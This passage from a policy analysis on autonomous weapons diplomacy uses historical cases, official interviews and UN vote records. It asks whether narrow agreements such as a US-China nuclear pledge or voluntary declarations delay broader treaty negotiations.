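Diplomats have limited time, and an issue that already has public attention can take up most of that time. By the time negotiations on the CCW began in 1978, governments had proposed restrictions on several weapons, including napalm and cluster munitions. The 1980 convention restricted napalm and other incendiary weapons in one of its three protocols. States did not agree on a cluster munitions treaty until 2008.

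Rosert (2018) asks why in *Salience and the emergence of international norms*. Both weapons caused terrible injuries, the United States had used both on a huge scale in Vietnam, armies considered both effective, and governments discussed them in the same forums. But napalm received far more attention. Rosert counted references in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* from 1945 to 1980 and found 7.3 times as many to napalm as to the other weapon. Protests and other public actions against napalm were 14 times as frequent.

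Napalm had been in the news since the Korean War, when a report describing a victim's burns shocked readers who had seen the word almost daily. It then became a symbol of the Vietnam War. Newspaper reports of the Vietnam protests never mentioned cluster munitions. The UN Secretaries-General of the 1970s called for limits on napalm but neglected cluster munitions, because they saw reflecting public concern as part of their job.

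Seven governments led by Sweden had tried to ban both weapons in the talks that preceded the CCW. At a session in Lugano in 1976, their proposal on cluster munitions met resistance, and delegates turned to subjects that seemed easier to agree on. Two to three years later, only Mexico was still asking for a ban on cluster munitions. No government submitted a draft protocol on them to the main conference, and by then delegates were too busy with the details of the other proposals to revive ones they had dropped.

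This is good evidence that a crowded agenda can leave no room for a weapon that is already hard to restrict. It is weaker evidence that success uses up effort, since the delegates dropped cluster munitions four years before they agreed on napalm. The proposal first met opposition, and lack of time then made it difficult to bring back. Coverage in two English-language newspapers is also an imperfect measure of worldwide attention, although Rosert found a similar gap in UN debates.

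In a wider study, Rosert does blame the earlier agreements for the long delay in banning cluster munitions. The study examined several thousand documents up to 2008 and treated the delay as a side effect of the norms against incendiary weapons and anti-personnel mines, according to *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a summary from the German peace research institute PRIF. That explanation is plausible for the years after 1980. But the mine ban also gave the governments that met in Oslo in 2007 a model for their own treaty, so it may have drawn attention away from cluster munitions at first and helped to ban them later.

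Rosert's work also offers some encouragement to supporters of small steps, because it shows that pressure on governments can outlast the protests that created it. Public criticism of napalm had fallen sharply by the time the CCW talks began, because the Vietnam War was over and the press hardly covered the negotiations. Delegates still felt that the public expected a result. One warned that a convention without a protocol on incendiary weapons would resemble "a fire-brigade which had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". In the last days of the talks, the United States gave way, and the Soviet Union followed.

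People can easily picture a machine that hunts people, as they could picture napalm. An autonomous attack on a truck also kills people, but, as with cluster munitions, few people have an image of it. If the GGE runs short of time, delegates will probably drop limits on attacking vehicles and buildings before they drop general language about humans. Supporters of a two-tier treaty can reduce that risk by keeping both tiers in a single draft from the start, so that nobody has to find time to restore one later.

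### Officials who want everything and officials who want something

The most direct evidence about diplomats comes from *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Blanchard and Goussac held confidential interviews with government representatives from all the UN's regional groups and with people from non-governmental organisations, then compared the answers with official statements and documents. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the work. The report doesn't give the number of interviewees, so readers can't tell what share of officials held each view.

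Some interviewees judged every possible agreement on its own merits and would reject one that was too modest or narrow. One considered a ban unacceptable if it covered only autonomous weapons that do not exist. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that officials may take this position because they fear the chance to make rules is disappearing, or because they expect less ambitious states to use even a weak agreement to claim that they have done their duty.

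Other interviewees saw even a minimal or unenforceable agreement as something to build on. They thought "something is better than nothing", because a political declaration can influence governments while talks on firmer rules continue. But several people warned that governments sometimes treat such declarations as the end of the process. They wanted a declaration to come with a clear path to the next agreement.

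The interviews show that the fear of a modest agreement becoming a ceiling is common enough among professionals to affect their choices, but not that it is justified, because both groups were predicting what other governments would do. The fear can also cause some of the harm people fear. If ambitious states reject a modest agreement because they expect others to stop there, nobody finds out whether the others would have gone further.

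Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, argues that public debate hides most of what officials consider. They weigh the scope, timing, legal force and likely supporters of an agreement, but at the UN they seem to be choosing only between a treaty and no treaty. Governments may therefore agree on more than they realise. Blanchard accepts that so many separate considerations could also make a common position harder to find.

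Blanchard and Goussac report that officials wanted to avoid repeating the same work in several forums, partly because Geneva's disarmament calendar is full. Officials also broadly agreed that governments should not choose or begin a new course before the GGE's mandate expired at the end of 2026, because many feared prejudging the group's result. States were thus already holding back because of talks that had not yet produced an agreement.

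Many interviewees were prepared for several more years of talks, and some expected a treaty to take another decade. Others thought progress would require a clear and widely reported disaster involving autonomous weapons, just as Israel's use of cluster munitions in Lebanon in 2006 had helped bring about the 2008 convention banning them. On that view, a narrow agreement would use up little public pressure, because there is not much at present.

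### Votes before and after the nuclear pledge

The First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, so its record covers the periods before and after Biden and Xi's nuclear pledge of 16 November 2024.

| Vote | In favour | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | Two days of talks in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | That the CCW finish the elements of an instrument |
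| October 2026 | 163 | That the CCW advance to negotiations |

Support fell by five votes in the first committee vote after the pledge and then rose by seven. Neither change means much, because the totals move by similar amounts each year when the full General Assembly votes on the same text a few weeks later. In 2023 the number in favour fell from 164 to 152 between the two votes. It rose from 161 to 166 in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), and from 156 to 164 in 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Governments rarely change their policy within a month, so many of these differences probably depend on which delegations were present.

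The General Assembly voted on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the pledge, and the 166 votes in favour were a record. Neither government that had made the pledge turned against the resolution then. China abstained, as it had in 2023. The United States neither opposed the text nor abstained, although it had fought hard to keep a mandate for treaty negotiations out of it.

By November 2025 the United States was voting against the resolution on autonomous weapons. If the nuclear pledge had persuaded American officials that they had done enough, the administration that made the pledge should have been the first to change the vote, but the Trump administration changed it. It also opposed the broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 166 votes to 5 according to the Arms Control Association, and the resolution on human control of nuclear command, the subject of the pledge itself. Hostility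 to UN rules on AI explains all three votes, whereas satisfaction with the pledge would explain only some of them.

A second explanation is that the text asked for more, but this seems less important than the change of government. The 2025 version mentioned "future negotiation", which American diplomats had also resisted under Biden. However, it was milder in that it did not call for further talks in New York, which the United States had let go ahead the year before.

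Other measures of support rose after the pledge. By Automated Decision Research's count, the number of states ready to negotiate on the GGE's draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. The adoption of the set of elements on the night of 4 September 2026 is another small test, because it was a partial success on autonomous weapons themselves. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The following month, 163 states supported the strongest of the four resolutions. If the adoption had convinced governments that they had done enough, some should have objected to being asked for more so soon.

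The figures make a large, rapid loss of support very unlikely, but they do not rule out an effect. Support might have grown faster without the pledge, and a vote for a non-binding resolution is a poor measure of how hard a government is prepared to work.

### A crowded calendar in 2026

Governments that care about military AI had many meetings to attend in 2026. The REAIM summit on responsible military AI took place in February, followed by the GGE in March, the NPT review conference in April and May, and the GGE's final session from late August. The First Committee met in October, the CCW's Review Conference took place in November, and the parties to the nuclear ban treaty met until 4 December. A small foreign ministry may have a single diplomat for most of these meetings, while a large one can send different people to each.

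*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February summit in La Coruña, Spain, signed *Pathways to Action*, whereas more than 60 had endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. The new text was meant to turn the principles of the first two summits into practice. The United States signed in 2024 but not this time, and China, Russia and Israel also did not sign the new text.

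Fatigue could explain some of the missing signatures, but it doesn't fit the pattern very well. Tired governments would have stayed home, but 85 attended and most of them declined to sign. Those that declined included the largest military powers, which have the most diplomats. Hiebert blames those powers' loss of interest in limits, citing a Pentagon memo from the month before that ordered the removal of bureaucratic barriers to using AI. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) gives a different reason in its title. Both explanations would apply whether or not the earlier summits had succeeded.

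A third possibility is that governments found it easy to endorse principles but balked at measures that might change what their armies did. That would be a problem for incrementalists, because the first two summits would be little evidence of how states would respond to the next step. Downs and colleagues gave a similar warning about shallow treaties.

The summits have also made some governments wary of the substitution that critics describe. Several officials told Blanchard and Goussac that their countries had stayed away from initiatives outside the UN because they did not want those initiatives to take over the UN's role. Some were deeply sceptical of new norms from such initiatives and typically named REAIM as an example. A voluntary process can therefore lose support because states suspect it will replace a binding one.

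In October 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched its own forum on military AI within the centre on AI, peace and security it had opened that summer. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France helped pay for the centre, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do. Related projects will draft voluntary guidelines for industry and study how armed groups use AI.

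None of the five powers had supported resolution 80/23 the year before, so they seem more willing to fund discussion than to accept requests about their own weapons. The forum might help them agree on the definitions they lack, but it might also give them somewhere to send difficult questions. It was too new to have affected the Review Conference in November. Its effect will be easier to judge if governments start to argue in the GGE that UNIDIR is already dealing with a subject.

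The two narrow agreements would make very different demands on diplomats' time. Biden and Xi agreed on their pledge at a bilateral meeting, so it took no time in the GGE. An anti-personnel ban would have to compete for the ten days a year the GGE now has. Negotiators might spend many of those days on the wording of target profiles, as their predecessors spent the last CCW talks of the 1970s on the details of napalm. The shortage of time is therefore a serious argument against negotiating the ban separately from a general rule, but hardly one against nuclear pledges.

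### What governments cite when they refuse

If a narrow agreement limits what governments will later accept, we would expect them to cite it sometimes when they reject a broader one. The oldest agreement on autonomous weapons they could cite is the GGE's eleven guiding principles of 2019. The principles affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. The GGE adopted them without prejudice to a later treaty or declaration, because its members could not agree on which to choose.

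Discussion continued after the principles were adopted, although Germany's foreign ministry came close to presenting them as an achievement in themselves. The GGE went on to work on a "normative and operational framework", for which several states proposed a treaty. In October 2022, 70 states led by Austria called for work on "internationally agreed rules and limits". The CCW did not ask for the elements of an instrument until 2023. The principles may have contributed to that delay by giving governments a result to show for their efforts. But states had disagreed over a treaty before the principles were adopted, and that disagreement would have slowed the talks without them.

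Opponents of new rules cite existing law far more often. Russia does so regularly, and the American paper of November 2026 made a similar argument. A government can make this argument whether or not it has signed a narrow agreement. The guiding principles may make the argument slightly easier, because they record that every party accepts that existing law applies.

Voluntary declarations have a more ambiguous role. In the same paper, the United States proposed a new, non-binding text as an alternative to a protocol. This was clearly substitution, but the United States did not argue that an existing text had already solved the problem. Türkiye came closest to declaring an agreement final when it said in September that the GGE's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

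The nuclear pledge hardly appears in these arguments. The clearest case is a joint explanation of vote in which Britain, France and the United States repeated their pledge while rejecting resolution 80/23, but that resolution was itself about nuclear weapons. The reported reasons for US, Russian and Israeli opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons do not include the pledge. A few governments may have used the argument in statements that attracted no notice. Researchers could check this because Reaching Critical Will lists which delegations explained their votes on each First Committee resolution. Until they do, the argument looks rare, but nobody can reliably count how often it has been used.

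Its absence is not surprising. A promise about nuclear launches doesn't mention drones, so a diplomat could not easily cite it to defend a drone that attacks infantry. An understanding on "major military operations", such as the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, would be much more useful for that purpose. If Washington and Beijing publish it, their next statements in the GGE may show whether they will use it to argue that further rules are unnecessary.

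Supporters of a treaty have more often held back for the sake of ongoing talks. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that in 2024 Austria's disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, wanted the General Assembly to build momentum alongside the GGE and regretted that it had authorised only two days of discussion. Although 96 states attended those talks, according to Stop Killer Robots, Austria and its partners did not ask for more talks that autumn because they wanted to support the GGE. The mandate the CCW agreed in November 2026 will give governments the same reason to wait until 2028.
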